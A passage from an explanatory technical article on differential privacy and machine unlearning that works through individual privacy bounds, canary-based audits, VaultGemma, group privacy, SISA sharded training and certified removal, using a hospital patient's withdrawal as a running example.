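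In experiments on MNIST, the bound was computed for 100 randomly chosen images at several levels of privacy. The average privacy loss per step started above the standard figure, because the theorem is loose for the first few steps, then fell well below it. For some examples, ε improved more than tenfold. On CIFAR-10, images that the model classified correctly had lower privacy loss on average than images it got wrong, and the difference was clearest late in training. For some examples, adding more noise did not improve the bound, possibly because a noisier model fits the data less well and so keeps producing larger gradients.

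Unlike the individual values of Yu and colleagues, this bound is the kind that (ε, δ)-unlearning requires. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an example with a strong enough bound does not need to be unlearned, and they describe a deletion procedure based on the bound. When a request arrives, the developer calculates how far the current model's distribution could be from a retrained model's, keeps the current model if the distance is within an agreed budget, and otherwise retrains. They acknowledge that the procedure currently saves no computation, because computing the bound takes several training runs and retraining takes only one.

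The bound is also specific to a particular dataset. If other patients withdraw, the hospital has to calculate the effect of each deletion and add it to the total. Patients who resemble our patient may have helped the model fit her scan, so her bound could get worse when they leave.

The largest problem is that the strong individual bounds go to patients whose scans look like many others, and those records had little influence to begin with. A patient with a rare condition, whose scan the model never learns to classify, may produce a gradient at the clipping limit in every batch. Her individual ε would then be no better than the stated 7.8, which guarantees very little. Yu and colleagues suggest that groups with a larger ε, and so weaker protection, may also ask for deletion more often. Even the best-protected photograph in CIFAR-10 had an ε of 1.0, well above zero.

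The hospital also has to be careful about disclosing these numbers, because they depend on private data. Yu and colleagues proved that telling each person their own number doesn't weaken the others' privacy under the definition the paper uses, but publishing the full list could leak information.

### Measuring leakage by attack

An upper bound on ε may be large because the model leaks a lot or because the proof is pessimistic. Auditors try to find out which by attacking models. They choose a record that should be easy to detect, called a canary, and train many models with it and many without it. They then run a membership inference attack on all of them. If the attack flags a share t of the models trained with the canary and a share f of the others, rearranging the earlier limit on membership inference gives

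ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/f)

For example, if an attack flags 120 of 200 models trained with the canary and 20 of 200 trained without it, this suggests that ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8. At 95% confidence, sampling error lowers this bound to about 1.3. With 400 models, even a perfect attack could show only that ε is at least about 4.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports audits of this size on small image classifiers trained at a proved ε of 10. The attacker could plant one image in the training data but could see only the final model. Some canaries were mislabelled images, like the cat photograph labelled "chair". Others were images altered step by step until the model misclassified them, or artificial images built along the direction in which the training data vary least.

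| Canary | Measured ε, CIFAR-10 | Measured ε, MNIST | Proved ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 2.45 | 10 |
| Altered image | 1.14 | 3.03 | 10 |
| Artificial image | 2.93 | 3.46 | 10 |

An ε of 10 allows a probability ratio of about 22,000, while the highest measured value corresponds to a ratio of about 32. Even the measured values may be too high, because Modi and colleagues used statistical shortcuts, as earlier audits did, that can inflate the estimate.

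Modi and colleagues cite earlier audits that came within about 30% of the proved ε, so the gap does not show that the proof is loose in general. The first of these audits let the attacker set the canary's gradient directly, and later ones got similar results with access only to the final model. Attacks can therefore come close to the worst case that the proof allows, although an attack using an ordinary mislabelled photograph may fall far short of it.

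For models trained at a large ε, audits provide most of the evidence that private training had any effect. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes the formal guarantee at ε = 10 as almost meaningless, but says that training at this level may still protect privacy in practice. If the hospital had trained at that level, its reply to the patient would rely mainly on known attacks having failed, because the proof would guarantee little.

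### A language model trained privately from the start

Most developers who use differential privacy with language models apply it only when they fine-tune an existing model on sensitive data. This protects the fine-tuning data but does not erase anything the model memorized earlier. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it trained with DP-SGD from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest model trained this way whose weights can be downloaded.

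Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are short pieces of text. A sequence can contain several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each repetition counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

The noise multiplier was only 0.61, so a sequence at the clipping limit pushed the weights by more than one standard deviation of the noise whenever it was in a batch. The protection comes mainly from how rarely any one sequence was in a batch. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, and if the 13 trillion training tokens filled about 13 billion sequences, each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips.

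To test for memorization, the team took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted both exact matches and near matches, with up to 10% of the text changed. VaultGemma showed no memorization, unlike every earlier Gemma model they tested. Zero cases in a million samples implies, with 95% confidence, a rate below about three in a million.

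For a sequence that occurs only once, the proof establishes more than this test does. Suppose the sequence contains a random ten-digit number. A model trained without the sequence would guess the number correctly about once in ten billion attempts. The guarantee limits models trained on the sequence to an average of about 8.5 correct guesses in ten billion attempts.

Training with differential privacy lowered the model's accuracy considerably. The scores below are percentages. Gemma 3 1B is a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy.

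| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma lost a larger share of its score on TriviaQA, which asks for individual facts, than on the other two tests.

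### Why a failed attack does not prove zero influence

An audit covers only a few datasets, records and tests, so the ε it measures is a lower bound that a better attack may raise.

In 2026, auditors at Google fine-tuned language models on the Enron emails, a public collection of real business correspondence. They planted canaries that another copy of the model had written at a high "temperature", a setting that makes its text more unusual. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) reports that under private fine-tuning these canaries leaked in cases where no older type had shown significant leakage. The cutoff for significance was generous, requiring an attack to catch 75% of the canaries with a false alarm rate of 25%. In a test with only the older canaries, those models would have seemed safe. Mitchell and colleagues call low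 measured leakage necessary but often insufficient for considering a model private.

Audits are also least informative at the small values of ε that matter most for erasure. They now need less computation, because auditors can plant many canaries in a single training run instead of training hundreds of models, a development that *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces. But *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports single-run audits at proved values of ε from 8 down to 1, and at ε = 1 even optimized canaries no longer gave a consistent advantage. The paper attributes this mainly to the noise, which weakens the signal that every audit depends on.

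Modi and colleagues also showed that a developer can lower the measured ε without changing the proved one. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly discards the examples with the largest gradients, up to 10% of the training set in total. The measured ε fell to 0 in four of the six audits in the table above and to 0.07 and 0.69 in the other two, while the proved ε stayed at 10.

They then designed an attack against the filter on MNIST. It used 500 canaries that pushed the weights one way and 600 slightly weaker ones that pushed them the opposite way, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter discarded the stronger group and left the weaker one unopposed. The measured ε for the canaries as a group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. The attack required direct control over the gradients, and the team could not reproduce it with ordinary inputs.

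In another experiment, closer to the patient's situation, they optimized a single canary image to evade the filter for as long as possible. It stayed in the training data for an average of about 17 of the 100 passes before the filter caught it. Until then, its gradient contributed to the weight updates whenever the program drew it into a batch. They audited the filtered training with this canary and measured an ε of 0.

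## Why the bound cannot be zero, and how it weakens for many examples

An audit can measure an ε of 0, but a training algorithm whose true ε and δ are both 0 cannot learn anything. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a method of unlearning for this reason. The proof is short and also shows how broadly the objection applies.

### Zero influence for every record at once

With ε = δ = 0, the factor e^ε is 1, so for any neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set W of models,

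Pr[A(D) ∈ W] ≤ Pr[A(D′) ∈ W]

Swapping D and D′ gives the opposite inequality, so the two probabilities are equal. Neighbouring datasets therefore lead to exactly the same distribution of models.

We can now remove the hospital's 10,000 records one at a time until none are left. Each dataset along the way is a neighbour of the next, so the distribution never changes, and A(D) has the same distribution as A(∅), where ∅ is the empty dataset. The same is true of any other hospital's records, so the algorithm produces the same distribution of models whatever data it receives.

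An ε just above zero is hardly better than zero. With δ = 0, each removal can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so n removals can change it by a factor of at most e^(nε). At ε = 0.00001, a model trained on all 10,000 records is at most about 1.11 times as likely to have any given property as a model trained on nothing. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, notes that the definition stops being useful once ε is below 1/n.

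Keeping ε at 0 and allowing only a positive δ would not work for the hospital, as Vadhan shows for neighbours that differ in one row. If δ is at most 1/(2n), the same chain of changes implies that the algorithm might as well ignore the data at least half the time. If δ is any larger, an algorithm can satisfy the definition and still publish a randomly chosen patient's record in half of its runs.

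The chain also gives a minimum ε for learning. Suppose an untrained model misclassifies half of all scans and the hospital's model misclassifies 10%. Then 0.5 ≤ e^(nε) · 0.1, so with n = 10,000, ε must be at least ln(5)/10,000, or about 0.00016. The proof therefore shows why ε cannot be 0, but it doesn't explain why developers often use much larger values, such as 1 or 8.

The proof also depends on every record having zero influence in advance. It does not rule out giving one patient's record zero influence once the hospital knows whose record to delete. In the earlier average of five numbers, deleting the 10 gives 5 and deleting the 2 gives 7, and neither result depends on the deleted number. A deletion procedure can return a different answer to each request, but an algorithm with ε = δ = 0 would have to publish a single distribution that was right for both requests and for the original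 data, which is impossible unless it ignores the numbers.

### Why accuracy on rare cases needs a larger ε

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which introduced the memorization score, Feldman (2019) offers a better explanation for the larger values. Neural networks often label 95–100% of their training examples correctly but only 50–80% of new ones, so they must be memorizing many labels. Feldman argues that for some kinds of data, any learner has to memorize labels to reach the best possible accuracy.

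The argument treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different presentations of a disease, with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Memorizing the label of such an example will help with future patients if its subpopulation makes up about one case in n, but is almost useless if the subpopulation is far rarer. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorize both.

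Feldman turns this into a bound on accuracy:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in n examples:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

The averages are over the possible frequencies α. Feldman considers 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then alone in their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten equally likely labels, guessing would get a tenth of them right, so the added error would be about 7 points, on top of a best possible error of 15%.

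Differential privacy limits how many of these lone examples a model can get right. Suppose nothing else in the data helps predict an example's label. A model trained without that example gets the label right a tenth of the time on average, so a private model trained with it is right at most e^ε/10 + δ of the time. With δ close to 0, Feldman's example gives the following limits.

| ε | Highest accuracy on lone training examples | Smallest possible rise in error |
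|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 7.2 points |
| 0.5 | 16% | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 27% | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 74% | 2.1 points |
| 2.3 | 100% | 0 |

A small ε therefore makes the model worse on this kind of data. This particular loss disappears when ε is above 2.3, but at 2.3 the bound already permits complete memorization of a lone example, so the hospital cannot have both a strong guarantee for its most unusual patients and a model that learns from them.

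The accuracy loss varies between groups. Feldman compares two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each, one contributing 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. Limiting the memorization score to one half, which here corresponds to an ε of about 1.8, lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 points for the smaller one.

These figures depend on two assumptions in the data model: that the learner doesn't know beforehand which subpopulations are rare, and that learning one example's label carries over to similar cases. The model does not imply that memorization always helps. For example, a cat photograph labelled "chair" among thousands of correctly labelled cats comes from a common subpopulation, and memorizing its label does not improve accuracy.

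Experiments broadly support the theory. Feldman cites work by Papernot and colleagues in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a harder set of photographed house numbers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists later confirmations on images and text, but says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

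Retraining avoids most of this cost, because a hospital that trains without privacy can learn from its rarest patient until she withdraws.

### Several records at once

The hospital's argument for doing nothing covers one record. To extend it to k records, remove them one at a time and write p₀, p₁, …, p_k for the probabilities of some property W along the way. Each step satisfies the original definition, so

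p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ

p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ

and so on. Substituting each line into the one before it gives

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · p_k + δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The terms in the bracket form a geometric series that sums to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The resulting guarantee for k records is called group privacy. Under pure differential privacy, the bound is kε, but when δ is above 0, there is also a δ term that grows much faster than k. The table starts from ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

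| Records deleted | Permitted probability ratio | Permitted extra allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 162,755 | 0.95 |

For ten records, the guarantee would allow a property found in one of every 22,000 models trained without them to appear in every model trained with them. At thirteen records the allowance exceeds 1, so the inequality holds for any two distributions.

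The growth in δ is partly a weakness of the general formula. Suppose the single training step with σ = 4 from the earlier description of DP-SGD is certain to use all ten records. Together, they can move the clipped sum by up to ten clipping lengths. A calculation specific to normal noise shows that δ can stay at 0.00001 if ε rises to about 13. This δ is much better than the one from the general formula, but the permitted ratio is now over 400,000.

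If ten unrelated patients withdraw, each still has a guarantee of ε = 1 for her own record, because the model's distribution is close to that of a model trained without her but with the other nine. Only the weaker bound for ten records limits how far the model's distribution can be from that of a model retrained without all ten. This matters when the records have something in common. If the ten patients are relatives with the same inherited condition, an attacker could detect that the family took part even if they couldn't detect any single member.

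The hospital could plan for this by choosing a smaller ε at the start. To promise a total of ε for m deletions under pure differential privacy, it needs ε/m per record. If it expects 1% of its 10,000 patients to withdraw and wants a total ε of 0.5, each patient's ε must be 0.005. To publish the total severity score, which was only 41, the hospital would then have to add Laplace noise with a scale of 200.

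Spreading the requests over time doesn't help. Huang and Canonne prove that the same formula applies when a developer handles k deletion requests one after another, each within ε and δ, using a procedure that leaves the model unchanged when there are no requests.

### What counts as one record

All these bounds depend on the number of records, so it matters what the developer treats as a record. McMahan and colleagues allow a record to be a single example, one user's whole update, or a "microbatch" of about ten examples whose gradients the program averages before clipping.

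The choice makes a large difference to the patient with twelve scans. If each scan is a record with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, her twelve scans together have ε = 6 and δ ≈ 0.006, which permits a probability ratio of 403. If the hospital instead clips her combined update and calculates ε = 0.5 per patient, the permitted ratio is 1.65 however many scans she has. This protects her much better, but the model can learn less from patients with long histories.

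Text is harder to divide by person. The training mixture in *VaultGemma* included each document from most sources fewer than three times, but each copy counts as a separate record. Suppose a document containing a random ten-digit number appeared seven times, the maximum. For all seven copies together, the guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence weakens to ε = 14, which allows a probability ratio of about 1.2 million, and δ rises from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.00002.

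For a single copy, the bound keeps the rate of correct guesses below one in a billion. For seven copies, it allows about 1.4 in 10,000. If the number had only six digits, seven copies would make the bound too weak to rule out a model that always guessed correctly. Someone whose name and address appeared in fifty sequences would have no meaningful guarantee. The team's tests found no memorization, so the model may do much better than these limits, but the proof guarantees only the limits.

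Duplicates are also a problem for exact unlearning. If the developer retrains without one of seven copies, the new model still learns the number from the other six. The removed copy has no influence, so the procedure meets the definition of exact unlearning, but the person who asked for the removal has gained almost nothing. A useful forget set has to contain every copy, so the developer has to find them first.

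### How many deletions a model can take

Copying records also shows why protecting groups is unavoidably hard. Huang and Canonne prove this by taking an algorithm that protects any group of m records and running it on a dataset of n/m different records, each copied m times. Changing one original record changes m copies, so the algorithm must protect each original individually. The copying doesn't change the average, so when computing an average, protecting any 100 of the hospital's 10,000 records is at least as hard as protecting each patient in a hospital with only 100.

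Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of records a procedure can delete while satisfying (ε, δ)-unlearning and remaining accurate. They require its expected error on new data to stay within 0.01 of the best possible, even for the most damaging choice of records.

Even a procedure that removes records perfectly can handle only a limited number of deletions before accuracy suffers. Suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads, with the squared distance from one half as its excess error. From 1,000 flips with 500 heads, it correctly estimates one half. If all the deleted records are heads, 100 deletions reduce the estimate to 0.44, and about 166 raise the excess error to 0.01. The estimate still exactly matches the remaining data, but those data no longer represent the coin. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no procedure can delete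 more than a certain fraction of the dataset and keep the excess error small, even with access to every retained record.

Capacity is much lower for a developer who trains privately and ignores the forget set. A group of m records can shift the fitted parameters by a distance proportional to m/n. Hiding that shift takes noise proportional to m/(nε) in each of the model's d parameters, which adds up to a total displacement of about √d · m/(nε). Keeping the displacement below a fixed limit gives a capacity, leaving out constants and logarithms, of about

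nε/√d

Sekhari and colleagues also show that, for some problems, a procedure that ignores the forget set cannot delete even one record when n is below a constant times √d/ε.

A procedure that uses the forget set can do better. It can estimate how far the deleted records moved the parameters and reverse most of that shift, the approach behind certified removal algorithms. The remaining error is proportional to (m/n)² rather than m/n, so it needs much less noise to hide. The same calculation then gives a capacity of about

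n√ε/d^(1/4)

With a million records, 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, these formulas give 10,000 deletions for the developer who ignores the forget set and 100,000 for the one who uses it. At ε = 0.1, they give 1,000 and about 32,000. The constants are unknown, so only the comparison between the two developers is informative.

To get the better rate, the developer has to store a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. This matrix has d² entries, which is 100 million for this model and 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion parameters. The proof requires ε of at most 1 and a convex loss, meaning one with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The loss and its curvature must also change at a limited rate as the parameters change. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the result does not cover them.

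Huang and Canonne settled the rate for procedures that store nothing except the model. If α is the permitted excess error, the capacity for convex losses with a limited rate of change is, up to a constant,

nεα/√(d · log(1/δ))

Private training with no later action achieves this rate, and for at least one loss no such procedure can beat it. The proof of the upper limit uses algorithms that are differentially private for groups of m records. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the capacity scales with √α instead of α. Reducing the permitted error α from 0.01 to 0.0025 cuts the capacity to a quarter when it scales with α and to half when it scales with √α. When δ = 0, a gap remains between the capacity that private training achieves, which is proportional to α²/d, and the known upper limit, which is proportional to α/d.

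Huang and Canonne describe the capacity as a bonus for developers who have already accepted lower accuracy in exchange for privacy, and do not recommend private training merely to avoid processing deletions. For developers who need only deletion, later work has widened the gap. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proves a capacity of at least a constant times n√α, regardless of the number of parameters, when the deleted records come from the same distribution as the rest. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove limits on procedures that receive only the model and the forget set, showing that extra information is sometimes essential.

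### Knowledge spread over many records

Deletion capacity measures how many records a developer can remove, but removing a record may leave most of what the model learned from it. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining examples from unlearning a concept by which model the result should match. Let D be the training set, S the examples named in a request, and S_full all the training examples of some concept, including those in S. Untraining S means matching a model trained on D \ S. Unlearning the concept means matching a model trained on D \ S_full, even though the developer may have only the examples in S to work from.

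Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 scans show pneumonia and one of those patients withdraws. If the hospital trained with ε = 0.5 per scan and a negligible δ, its model is already close in distribution to one trained without her scan, so the hospital doesn't need to change the model to untrain her scan at that tolerance. To remove the concept of pneumonia, the hospital would have to compare its model with one trained without any of the 500 scans. The exponent kε is then 250, so the guarantee places no practical limit on the difference between the two models. A model can therefore diagnose pneumonia well and still give a strong guarantee to each patient whose scan helped train it.

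How untraining changes a model depends on the two kinds of influence described earlier. If the forget set has little influence on predictions for its own members or for other examples, the model should not change. If it influences only predictions for its own members, the model should lose its accuracy on them and keep its accuracy on other examples. If it also influences predictions for other examples, those should get worse too. Unlearning a concept, by contrast, should always leave the model no better on the forget set than a model that never encountered the concept.

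A test for one goal can therefore mislead about the other. A membership inference attack might fail to detect any of the examples in S, which is the desired result for untraining, while the model still retains the concept it learned from the rest of S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the developer had found only some of the corrupted examples.

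Facts about a person can also be spread across many examples. If forty news articles in a language model's training data mention a politician's illness, the model can still learn of it from the other thirty-nine after one is erased. A small ε per article makes erasing that one unnecessary but guarantees almost nothing about the combined influence of all forty. To remove the fact, the developer would have to identify every article that supports it, and for some abilities no such list of examples exists. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images, which a model may learn from a great many examples.

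The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every example of the concept. If our patient is the only person in the data with her condition, retraining without her scan also removes whatever the model learned about the condition from the data. A model trained with a small ε would have learned very little about the condition from her scan.

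## Removing an example after training: retraining and certified unlearning

Private training has to protect every patient's record in advance. Once a patient asks for deletion, the hospital has to hide only her record and can use the other 9,999 freely. Deletion methods differ in how much of the model they recompute and in whether any trace of the deleted record remains.

### Retraining from scratch

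The hospital can delete her scan and train again with the same settings, which is exact unlearning by construction. This works for any training algorithm and any number of deleted records. Bourtoule and colleagues consider it an advantage of retraining that non-experts can understand it.

The drawback of retraining is the computation it takes. If training takes a day and somebody withdraws every day, the hospital never stops training. It could collect requests and retrain once a month, but then the first person to ask could wait up to a month while the old model stays in use.

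### Training in pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training so that retraining takes less computation. Their main experiments used 20 shards and 50 slices. With those settings, SISA would work as follows on the hospital's 10,000 scans:

1. Divide the scans at random into 20 shards of 500, with each scan in one shard only.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and pass nothing between them.
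3. Within a shard, divide the scans into 50 slices of 10. Train on slice 1 and save the weights, continue on slices 1 and 2 and save again, and so on until the model has trained on all 50.
4. To classify a new scan, run all 20 models and take a majority vote.
5. To delete a scan in slice 31 of shard 7, load the weights that shard 7's model had after slice 30 and continue training from there without the scan.

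Neither the other 19 models nor the saved weights were trained on the deleted scan, so the result has the same distribution as if the whole SISA procedure had been run without it. This is still exact unlearning, but compared with retraining a set of 20 small models rather than one large model.

For a single request, sharding cuts retraining by a factor of 20. Slicing cuts it further by a factor of at most 1.5 on average, because a request that falls in an early slice still requires most of the shard's training. The savings shrink when the developer handles several requests together, since K random requests affect an expected fraction 1 − (1 − 1/20)^K of the shards. The table compares the savings from sharding alone, calculated with this formula, with the speed-ups Bourtoule and colleagues reported for sharding and slicing together.

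| Dataset | Requests in the batch | Sharding alone, calculated | Reported speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 3.0 times | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 1.7 times | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 39 | 1.2 times | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet loss is in top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the correct answer is among the model's five best guesses. With 20 shards, each model trains on only about 64 images of each kind of object. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes reduced the average loss from about 16 points to about 12. Starting from a pretrained network helped much more. When the team pretrained on ImageNet and sharded only the later training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using ten shards reduced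 ordinary accuracy by about 4 points and top-five accuracy by less than 1 point. However, the developer can then delete only the CIFAR-100 data with little computation.

The speed-up disappears once a batch contains about three times as many requests as there are shards. If 100 of the hospital's patients withdrew together, removing their scans would almost certainly mean retraining on 19 or all 20 of the shards. Handling the requests one at a time would be worse, because each would take about a twentieth of a full training, for a total of about five full trainings.

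### Later methods for exact deletion

Most successors to SISA (2019) also confine each record to one part of the model. Many leave a pretrained model unchanged and make only the fine-tuning data removable. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, wanted to avoid taking a system offline while it retrains. They fine-tune small add-on weights in each layer of the network, one layer at a time, so that each layer's add-on depends on one more slice of data than the previous layer's. If a deleted record is in slice 3, the developer switches off the add-ons that used slice 3, and the rest of the model can continue to serve users. The model gets less accurate as the developer switches off more add-ons. A deletion in slice 1 would disable all of them, so the developer trains several copies in advance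 with the slices in different orders. The team tested this method on models with 86 million to 13 billion parameters.

Another approach removes data by subtraction. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of a pretrained model for each client, then add up the weight changes in one merged model. To remove a client, the developer retrains only that client's copy and subtracts its weight changes from the merged model. With 500 clients, removing all of them this way took about 250 times less computation than retraining on the pooled data after each request. The retraining must reproduce the original weights exactly, so it needs the same software and hardware, and it uses the client's data once more.

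*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) avoids even that retraining for most records. Its model sorts similar inputs into bins and stores only sums and counts of prediction errors for each bin. To delete a record, the developer subtracts its contribution. If the record belongs to the small sample that trained the fixed part of the model (0.5% of the data in the main tests), the developer has to rebuild everything. One version was within 2 percentage points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 datasets, and on tasks with few classes its expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter. But that version erases only the label, so it would remove our patient's diagnosis and leave a trace of her scan in how the model draws its bins. A stricter version removes both but is less accurate.

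A large language model can also have removable parts. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built models of up to 37 billion parameters from separately trained "experts", each holding what the model learned from one owner's dataset. Removing an expert removes its whole dataset without further training. This works for a hospital that wants to withdraw from a shared model, but if one patient wants to withdraw from the hospital's dataset, someone would need to retrain the hospital's expert.

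All these designs depend on information staying in its own part of the model. *IDSISA* (2026) improves accuracy by letting the models for different shards learn from each other's outputs, but this removes the isolation that made deletion simple. It restores exact deletion by also retraining every model that learned, directly or indirectly, from the affected one. The survey *SoK* (2026) concludes that the basic conflict between efficient deletion and a large system remains. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that SISA-style training is rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a specialised training process and much more storage. For example, 20 shards with 50 slices each require 1,000 saved copies of the weights.

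### Certified removal: correct, bound, mask

Guo and colleagues avoid retraining by adjusting the existing weights to approximately the values that retraining would have produced. Their method applies to linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. Here w* denotes the trained weights, Δ the deleted example's share of the gradient at w*, and H the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data.

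1. **Correct.** Take one step, called a Newton step, towards the retrained solution:

   w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

2. **Bound the remainder.** At the exact retrained solution, the loss on the remaining data has slope zero. After the correction a small slope is left, and its size is at most

   4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

Here C limits the length of one example's gradient, γ limits how quickly the curvature changes, λ is the strength of the penalty, and n is the number of examples.

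3. **Mask it.** When first training the model, add a random term b·w to the loss. If ε′ is the bound from step 2, normally distributed b with a standard deviation of cε′/ε in each coordinate gives (ε, δ)-unlearning with δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2).

The correction assumes that the loss is a parabola. This is true for least-squares regression, so the remainder is exactly zero and the developer needs no noise, as with the average of five numbers. For other losses, the remainder is not zero.

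Suppose the hospital has a logistic model with a single weight w, which gives every scan the same probability of being malignant, 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The hospital trains it on ten scans with λ = 0.1. One patient then withdraws, leaving seven malignant scans and two benign ones. Ignoring noise for now, retraining on those nine gives w = 0.8249. The deleted scan could have been malignant or benign.

| Deleted scan | Weight before deletion | After the corrective step | After retraining | Bound on the remaining slope |
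|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.8969 | 0.8242 | 0.8249 | 0.012 |
| Benign | 0.5828 | 0.8186 | 0.8249 | 0.125 |

In the first row, the loss on the nine remaining scans has a slope of 0.2 and a curvature of 2.75 at the old weight. The corrective step therefore lowers the weight by 0.2/2.75, or about 0.073. The retrained weight is 0.072 below the old one, so the step overshoots by about 1%.

Without noise, that small overshoot reveals whether the deleted scan was malignant, even though the published weight is close to the retrained one. Anyone who holds the nine remaining scans can retrain on them, get 0.8249, and compare it with the hospital's published 0.8242. The deleted scan must have been malignant, because deleting a benign one would have left 0.8186.

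At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4. A random b with a standard deviation of 0.6 can then mask a remaining slope of up to 0.6/4.4, or about 0.137, which is enough for both rows. Suppose the hospital drew b = 0.5 when it trained on the original ten scans, eight malignant and two benign. After the malignant scan is deleted, the corrected weight is 0.6498. Retraining with a fresh b typically gives a weight within about 0.2 of 0.82, so 0.6498 would not look unusual to an outsider. But retraining with the same b would have given 0.6507. The deleted scan still shifts the published weight by 0.0009, and anyone who learned b could detect the shift. The noise hides the shift but does not remove it, which is why Bourtoule and colleagues do not accept the method as erasure.

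The bounds in the last column come from Guo and colleagues' second formula, which uses the actual data. The general formula in step 2 gives a bound of 11 for both rows, which would require far more noise. In their experiments, the general bound was also several orders of magnitude larger than the one computed from the data.

The noise is added during training, so it lowers accuracy before anyone withdraws. The noise level also limits how many deletions are possible before retraining. Each deletion adds its own bound to a running total, and the developer has to retrain when the total exceeds what the noise can mask. For a model trained on a million photographs of scenes, enough noise to allow more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. One deletion took about half a second, compared with 124 seconds for training. On handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed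 the largest corrections and so raised the total fastest, just as unusual scans get the weakest individual guarantees under DP-SGD.

The certificate did not cover the neural network that processed the photographs for the linear model, which other developers had trained on public images. If the hospital trained such a network on its own patients' data, it would have to train it privately and add the ε of that training to the ε of the certificate. This can still be more accurate than training every layer privately. On SVHN, at ε of about 0.1 and with support for ten deletions, a fully private network reached 22.7% accuracy, while a network with privately trained earlier layers and a last layer that allowed certified removal reached 71.2%.

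### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

The corrective step needs a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, instead continue training on the retain set with added noise. Their proof assumes nothing about the shape of the loss or how the developer trained the original model.

1. If the vector of trained weights is longer than a limit C₀, shrink it to that length.
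2. Compute a gradient on a batch from the retain set, and clip it to length C₁.
3. Move the weights a small step against the gradient, pull them all towards zero by a fixed fraction, and add normal noise to each one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the calculation reaches the desired ε and δ, then fine-tune on the retain set without noise.

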